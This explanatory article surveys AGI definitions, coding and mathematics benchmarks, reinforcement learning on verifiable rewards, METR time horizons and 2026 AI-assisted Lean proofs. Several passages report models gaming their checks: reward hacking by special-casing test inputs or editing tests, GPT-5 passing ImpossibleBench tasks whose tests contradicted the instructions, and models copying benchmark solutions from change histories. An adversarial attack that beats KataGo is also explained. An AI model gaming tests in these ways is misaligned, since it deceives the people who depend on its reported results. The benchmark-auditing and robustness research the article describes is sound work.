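# What AI systems can and cannot do, and when they might match human cognition

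## What human-level cognition means and how AI ability is tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with human-level cognition, meaning one that performs as well as people across the whole range of mental tasks. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper on military technology. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Leading AI companies now name AGI as their goal, forecasters predict when it will arrive, and some people who fear extreme risks from AI expect those risks to begin around then. There is no agreed definition of AGI. The definitions in use differ enough that one system could meet some and fail others, so a predicted date means little unless readers know which definition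 it uses.

### Models, agents and harnesses

Most of the AI systems covered here are built around a language model. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. It takes in text split into small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. To produce a reply, the system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Many current models also take in images and sound. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

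Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the right tokens slightly more probable. The model gets its vocabulary, its facts and much of its grasp of how arguments and computer programs are structured from this stage. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts whole tasks, each attempt is scored, and the algorithm makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The score may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check such as a program's test suite, which researchers call a verifiable reward. Pretraining mostly teaches a model to continue text as people would, and reinforcement learning can take it further, but only on tasks whose results can be scored.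 In most systems the parameters stop changing when training ends, so continual learning, or lasting improvement from later experience, is largely missing.

An agent is a model that acts in steps to reach a goal, without a person choosing each step. To fix a bug, for example, it reads some files, changes a line, runs the tests, looks at the error message and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times.

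A model only produces output, so when an agent "opens a file", ordinary software actually opens it. This software, called the harness or scaffold, passes the model's commands to the tools, feeds the results back and keeps the loop going. It often stores notes for later too. A test score therefore reflects the model and harness together. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, since developers often don't disclose its inner parts and the bare model would behave differently from the product people use. They also acknowledge that crediting the system for its tools is a bit like concluding that a person has become more intelligent when given a calculator, and that a test of historical memory becomes a test of web search once the system can go online. Careful testers check their harness first. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research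 nonprofit, validated its set-up by reproducing the figures that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

### What would count as arrival

Arguments about AGI mostly rely on a handful of definitions. Two come from researchers at Google DeepMind, the levels of AGI that Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed in *Position* (2023) and the cognitive framework of Burnell and colleagues. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, bases its definition on human intelligence testing. The research group AI Impacts surveys scientists who publish at the main AI conferences about "high-level machine intelligence". The forecasting website Metaculus runs two questions, each with its own list of tests.

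| Definition | Point of comparison | What counts as arrival | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues: "Competent AGI" | Adults who have the skill in question | 50th percentile or better on most cognitive tasks | Not required |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | 100% on tests of ten mental abilities | Excluded |
| Burnell and colleagues | A representative sample of adults with secondary education | No single pass mark; a percentile for each of ten faculties | Motor control on the list; touch and smell left for later |
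| AI Impacts: high-level machine intelligence | Human workers | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply | Included |
| Metaculus: "weakly general AI" | Fixed tests | One system passes all four tests | None |
| Metaculus: first "general AI" | Fixed tests | One system passes all four harder tests | Included |

Morris and colleagues classify AI systems by performance and generality. Performance runs from Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person) through Competent, Expert (90th percentile) and Virtuoso (99th) to Superhuman, while generality is either narrow or general. They require the ability to learn new skills but not a body. Competent AGI is closest to most earlier definitions, whereas the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", corresponds to Virtuoso. The phrase "most cognitive tasks" is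 the weak point because nobody had listed those tasks, and Morris and colleagues concede that systems cannot be rated unambiguously until there is a standard set. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel find the choice between narrow and general too crude and would prefer five grades of generality.

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from outside AI, which is its main appeal. They adapted its ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern IQ tests, which divides human cognition into broad abilities that psychologists identified from over a century of test results. Three of the domains concern memory: working memory, long-term memory storage (retaining new information) and retrieval (recalling stored information). The other seven are mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, reading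 and writing, vision, auditory processing and speed. Each domain is worth 10% of the total score and consists of small tasks, many of them trivial for people, such as recalling an address given earlier in the day. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory abilities in the human theory that this scheme leaves out. Hendrycks and colleagues omit them deliberately because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors and motors. A full score also requires more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, because it means mastering everything on the tests, which a college degree does not guarantee. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that even when the tests are based on the human theory, the evaluator still chooses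 how to adapt them to a machine, how much weight to give each domain and how to add up the domain scores.

The ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues overlap with that list but include attention, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, and social cognition. The main difference is that testers give the same unpublished tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to the AI system and to a large sample of adults, then report the share of people the system beats on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample. One at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in it, though Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny even then. This is still a plan, and the paper's profiles describe imaginary systems. Existing tests leave large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social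 cognition. Burnell and Kelly announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026) that Google had opened a public contest to fill these gaps.

The AI Impacts definition is far more demanding. "Every task" includes plumbing and nursing, and the machine must also be cheaper, so a robot that works as well as a plumber but costs ten times as much does not qualify. Respondents are told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is the qualification. They give much later dates when asked about whole occupations instead of tasks.

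Metaculus needs questions that a referee can settle, so it replaces the concept with a set of tests. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a text-only Turing test (a judge converses with it and believes it is a person), score 90% on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to, reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within about 100 hours of play. For the harder question, it must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and sound, score highly on a broad knowledge exam and on programming problems, and assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. A system could pass all the written parts years before any robot can assemble the car, and the question would stay open in the meantime.

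### What an average hides

A system with full marks in nine of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains and zero in long-term memory storage would have an AGI score of 90%. It would be excellent at calculus, but each day it would have forgotten the client, the project and the previous day's corrections. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this case, call the condition "amnesia", and advise reporting the score for each domain along with the total.

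GPT-5's profile had the same hole in it. Out of 10 points per domain it earned 10 in reading and writing, 10 in mathematics, 9 in general knowledge, 7 in reasoning, 6 in auditory processing, 4 each in working memory, retrieval and vision, 3 in speed, and 0 in memory storage. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, examined what happens to such a total when strengths may no longer make up for weaknesses. He used the generalised mean of the *n* domain scores *s*:

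$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lowering *p* gives the weakest domains more weight. As *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is zero if any domain scores zero. GPT-5 falls from 58% at *p* = 1 (Fourati's figure, one point above the published one) to 0% at *p* = −1. Averaged over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

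The direction of that result is more reliable than the exact number. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. The 16% he reports for GPT-5 at *p* = 0 depends on that choice, and would be about 25% with one ten-thousandth. Strengths can also partly make up for weaknesses. For example, developers paste entire codebases into a model's working memory to compensate for the missing storage. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this workaround costly and unsuitable for tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

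Researchers call such a profile jagged, meaning far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others that look similar. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces the word to a 2023 paper Ethan Mollick co-wrote on the "jagged technological frontier" and to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote of "jagged intelligence" a year later. The 2023 paper described an experiment with management consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the finding that AI substantially improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar.

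Newer models seem to have improved overall more than they have evened out their strengths and weaknesses. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), two of Google's Gemini 3 models had the highest overall estimates, but the order of strengths was largely the same across systems. Factual memory, language and social cognition ranked near the top, while planning actions and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight) ranked near the bottom. The details depend on who does the testing, though, and *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) counts understanding other people's minds among the weaknesses.

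Jaggedness is a practical problem because a model's skill at one task is not a reliable guide to its skill at another. Human abilities tend to rise and fall together, so an employer who sees a candidate do hard mathematics can safely assume that the candidate will remember the conversation. Gans (2026) therefore argues in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that providers should publish results by category of task, so that each organisation buying a model can weight them by the work it has.

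### How a benchmark works, and how it stops working

Much of the evidence about AI ability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for example, is a programming benchmark from 2023 that uses problem reports volunteers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write its own fix. It gets credit only if the new code passes two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that nothing else has broken. Many of the original tasks turned out to be vague or unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each task, and kept 500. Scores on these 500 tasks, called SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

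Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score too close to the attainable maximum for the test to tell them apart. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI questioned whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem report never mentioned. One task rejected any fix that lacked a function named `get_annotation`, though the model could not have known that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

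Those percentages apply only to the 138 hard problems that remained, not to all 500 in the benchmark. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every fair problem and no faulty one would score about 84%, just above the leading models' scores.

Some models had also seen the answers, because public code ends up in training data along with its solutions. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had learned about the tasks. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original repairs or the exact wording of problem reports, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's reference number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors thought almost impossible. OpenAI is not a neutral judge of a benchmark it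 competes on, but the evidence also counts against its own model, and the research institute Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The page also says that Epoch significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so part of any rise in scores across that month may not be due to the models.

OpenAI told developers to move to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had designed to be harder and more resistant to leaks (Scale AI, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249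 broken (34.1%). OpenAI concluded that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

A model can score 80.3% on a benchmark with 30% of its tasks broken because not all the broken tasks are impossible. Some have tests so lax that a half-finished repair passes. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents in 4.1%. Models can also cheat. The ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after it caught some models copying solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set that counted only the unsolvable tasks and put them at 15 to 24%. That would make the highest score possible without cheating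 between 76% and 85%. A model at 80.3% may have solved nearly every fair task, or it may have missed many and gained points on tasks it should have failed.

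## Tasks whose answers can be checked: mathematics, code and games

AI systems are strongest in mathematics, code and board games, largely because of how developers train them. Developers can use the test suites from SWE-bench to train a model as well as to grade it. A computer can run these tests as often as a developer likes, and each run ends in a pass or a fail. A computer can also check mathematics problems that have a known numerical answer, and board games, whose rules determine the winner.

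### Training on verifiable rewards

A developer who wants a model to improve at competition mathematics can start with a problem whose answer is known. The model writes, say, 16 solutions, which differ because it chooses its tokens partly at random. A short program gives each solution 1 point if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm then changes the model's parameters so that the tokens in the successful solutions become a little more probable and those in the failed ones a little less. The developer repeats this with thousands of other problems, using the updated model to write each new batch of solutions.

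Group relative policy optimization, a widely used version that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If attempt *i* earns the reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, the algorithm pushes the probability of its tokens up or down in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the 16 rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. When 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a push of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. When only one succeeds, its push is +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. When all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, there is no push in any direction, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

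A model can learn to reason without being shown how. DeepSeek (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, rewarded one model only for correct answers and for laying out its work in the required format. During training, its success rate on a single attempt at problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions also became longer as it began to check and revise its own work.

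Go programs had already shown how well this kind of learning can work when exact rules determine the winner. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with random moves and learned by playing against itself, so its opponent was always at the right level. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations and usually found a better move than its neural network would have chosen alone. The network then learned to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, which made the next round of searching stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

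A mathematical proof is harder to check than a numerical answer or the outcome of a game. A checker that looks only at the result will reward a faulty argument that happens to reach the right answer. Lean, which Taylor (2026) describes in *Lean for the working mathematician* as both a programming language and a proof assistant, avoids this problem by checking every step. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains that a large outer layer translates what a person or model has written into a minimal formal language, and a small program called the kernel then checks the translation and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. A model can therefore propose a step, read the error message and try again, both in training and later when it works on an open problem.

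Human referees could take years to check a proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years of review, twelve referees were only "99%" sure of it, according to Xataka. Hales then started a project to check every step by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014. In 2026 Anthropic's AI system generated 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved in the 1990s.

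### What models proved in 2026, and who checked it

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of unpublished problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to match research mathematics. When Tier 4 opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later corrected the benchmark, which had errors in 42% of its problems across all levels. The new Tier 4, from June 2026, had 43 problems. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The corrections make it hard to compare the two scores exactly, but they cannot explain such a large rise. A bigger concern is that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has had access to many of its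 problems.

Open problems avoid this difficulty because they have no known answer to leak. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians' reactions ranged from excitement to frustration, but says that AI has clearly become remarkably good at proving theorems.

It is less clear how many of the 722 papers are correct. About 45% came with some Lean code. Three of the others have been retracted because of a sign error. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains what the code can and cannot guarantee. He would ask of any AI-written proof whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a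 flaw in Lean.

Even a careful reader can get the first question wrong. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and every *n* ≥ 3. Lean accepts this statement, but its natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard has no reason to think the remaining proofs would fail his tests, but nobody had run them systematically when he wrote on 12 November.

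Eight days later, on 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge made a much larger claim. He said that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and he posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every zero of the zeta function, outside a well-understood "trivial" family, has a real part of exactly 1/2. The function's zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers.

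A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics on which most Lean work builds, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several proof checkers, some written in different programming languages, then accepted the result. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof, which matters because Lean's kernel has had bugs.

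Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no added unproved assumptions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The library also proves a generalized hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions and not for every function that mathematicians include in the hypothesis.

As far as anyone can tell, the logic holds, but the proof is hard to understand. Alpöge published no readable version and said that one would run to more than 250,000 pages, a figure he later called a joke. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions of the proof, of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Both passed the automatic checks. Sernau's team acknowledged in ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* that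 no mathematician had read the shortened proof all the way through when it appeared.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has broken the central argument into 15 steps. The argument builds mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large, and the conflict between these requirements produces the exponent 1/2. The 22 November version of Rubinstein's account was 265 pages long and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. A project called rh-lean-roadmap has published a 1,687-page exposition, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has prepared one of 1,155 pages. Both were produced with a great deal of help from AI, and neither has had a full independent review by people. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, critics had raised points of terminology and technique by 30 November but had documented no fundamental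 error.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The listing follows from the institute's rules and isn't a sign of doubt about the code. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a solution must first appear in a qualifying publication, after which at least two years must pass and the solution must gain general acceptance among mathematicians. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival 900-page draft proof without AI, which other mathematicians are still working through.

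Alpöge chose the approach, starting from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet expert in them, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked earlier, though Anthropic says that attempt unintentionally led to a lesser new result. The November proof is stronger evidence of what a strong model can do when an expert points it in a promising direction than of what it would do alone.

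Mathematics of this kind has also begun to affect security. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency for codebreaking and secure communications, issued a statement with two other federal bodies. It said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use, but that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The statement linked the warning to the companies' newest models' skill at mathematics. The agency named neither the affected systems nor the exact discoveries (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*), so the public can't tell how much of the work the models did. One finding that Anthropic announced two days before the statement would require a quantum computer to exploit, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes such threats as largely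 hypothetical for now. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that they had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

### Does the training add abilities?

A model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. Some researchers therefore suspect that training on verifiable rewards only makes a model more consistent at things it could already do. They test the idea with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

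$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves the problem, while pass@*k* with a large *k* shows whether it can solve the problem at all.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens and hundreds. With enough attempts, the base models could solve almost every problem that the trained models could.

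A made-up example with two problems shows how the lines can cross. Suppose the untrained model solves the easy problem 30% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time. After training, it solves the easy one 90% of the time and never solves the hard one, because the algorithm has concentrated probability on the approach that usually works. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

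In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) objected that this comparison counts a correct answer as a success even when the model reached it through bad reasoning. On the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses have about a 63% chance of including the right answer to a given problem. When Wen and colleagues counted only attempts with both sound reasoning and a correct answer, the trained model kept its lead on the AIME even at large values of *k*. They used another AI model to judge the reasoning, so the result depends on that model's judgments.

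Another reply is that the length of training matters. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed however many attempts it got. The gains were largest where the original model was weak. Together, the three papers suggest that short training on familiar mathematics mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, while longer training on unfamiliar tasks can teach it to solve problems it could not solve before.

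The results of 2026 do not settle the question as Yue and colleagues asked it, because nobody can sample an untrained model often enough to see whether it would ever write a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But they do make the distinction between reliability and ability look less important. A model that gets each step of a 1,000-step argument right half the time will complete the argument about once in 10<sup>301</sup> attempts, which in practice means never. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time, so making a model more reliable on single steps can give it a new ability on the whole task.

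Lean complicates this calculation, because a model that can check each step doesn't have to start again after a mistake. Even the 50% model would need only about two tries per step. But Lean confirms only that a step is valid, not that it helps prove the theorem, and choosing among millions of valid steps is the hard part of mathematics. The finished systems also combine the trained model with a harness, a great deal of computing and, in Alpöge's case, an expert, so a successful proof can't show which of these was responsible.

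Mathematicians can look for new ideas in the proofs. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the full Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found the result a "colossal shock", though he saw in the proof many things that people had already toyed with but never managed to put together. His first impression of the November proof was that it was completely different, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. If a full reading confirms that impression, it will be hard to argue that these systems only repeat familiar methods more reliably. However, no one has yet produced a complete human account of the proof.

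Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably their hardest mental endeavour. That may be right about mathematics, but Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skill will not carry far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and code, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding. No checker can score a wedding plan in a second, and models' judgement on such open-ended work remains weak.

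### Failures inside exact rules

Even in a game with perfect rules, a program that beats every human can still have weaknesses that a human never would. KataGo, a leading Go program, also learned by self-play and plays far better than the best professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, but played Go poorly enough that amateurs could beat it.

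In the best-known version of the attack, the attacker lures KataGo into enclosing a small group of the attacker's stones in a large ring, then surrounds that ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, although an ordinary club player would notice the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

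Self-play explains the gap, because a program that trains against itself trains on the positions that its own style produces, and strong players almost never build such rings. The rules would have scored the mistake correctly every time, but it hardly ever came up. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: a version of KataGo trained on hand-made examples of the attack, another trained against a series of new attackers, and a Go program with a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring.

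In Go, the check and the goal are the same, because the rules define what counts as winning. In programming they can differ, because the developer wants working software but the reward comes from passing the tests. Scoring well on the check without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. A model might write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or it might edit the tests. If the trick earns the reward, training reinforces it like any other successful attempt.

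*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models exploit tests instead of following instructions. It alters the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. One version changes a single expected value, so a model can pass only by departing from the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks altered this way. This rate does not estimate how often models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists, and GPT-5 may have passed some tasks because it took the tests to be a better guide than the instructions. But the result shows that a model can score high on visible tests while disregarding the stated task. The same behaviour also distorts estimates of the length of tasks a model can finish.

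When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, cheating fell to almost nothing. The people who checked the Riemann proof took similar precautions. They ran their checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in Alpöge's files could not affect them, and compared his theorem with a statement that neither he nor Claude had written.

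## Measuring how long a task AI can finish

A model's score on SWE-bench or FrontierMath gives little idea of how much work each problem takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which the research nonprofit METR uses to try to capture this. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR estimates that the leading model of March 2023 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and that the strongest model on its chart in May 2026 had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Researchers who re-analysed the data found the pace of growth much more reliable than the horizon of any one model.

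### From timed tasks to a curve

In January 2026, METR adopted a test called Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A short task might be to find a fact on the web, and a longer one to write a working function or train a classifier. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR pays professionals to do the tasks and times them, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. A typical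 task has about four human attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

To test an AI agent, METR first chooses and adjusts a harness using a small separate set of tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Software and staff check the runs for reward hacking, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore the suspicious ones. The agent's measured time horizon therefore depends partly on what the reviewers count as cheating.

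METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If *p*(*t*) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people *t* minutes, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\,\log_2 t$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α moves the whole curve up for a more capable model, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the base-2 logarithm, each doubling of *t* lowers the left side by β. Solving for the length at which the success rate equals *q* gives the horizon:

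$$t_q = 2^{\left(\alpha - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}$$

At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is simply 2<sup>α/β</sup>.

For example, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% and 27 minutes at 80% on METR's original set of tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.386. Going from 289 minutes to 27 takes log<sub>2</sub>(289/27) = 3.42 halvings, so β = 1.386/3.42 = 0.405, and α = 0.405 × log<sub>2</sub> 289 = 3.31. Each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. On this curve, Opus 4.5 would be expected to complete 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

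The same curve gives a 99% horizon of under seven seconds, which mostly shows that the curve is unreliable that far out. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Even the 80% horizon needs care. In *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes on the original tasks and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Opus 4.5 more than doubled GPT-5's 50% horizon but added only two minutes at 80%. The Decoder concluded that Opus 4.5 is mainly better on longer tasks, but the difference may also come from how the curve is fitted. Only two numbers describe the whole curve, so if a model starts to solve a few very long tasks, the curve gets flatter and predicts more failures on short tasks, whether or not the model fails at them. METR (2026), in *Clarifying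 limitations of time horizon*, acknowledges this problem and describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, considers the 80% horizons wrong by an order of magnitude.

### What a horizon does not tell you

The hours in a model's two-hour horizon are the time people took to do the tasks, used as a measure of difficulty, not the time the model works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. Stringing short tasks together does not make a long one. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair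 exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

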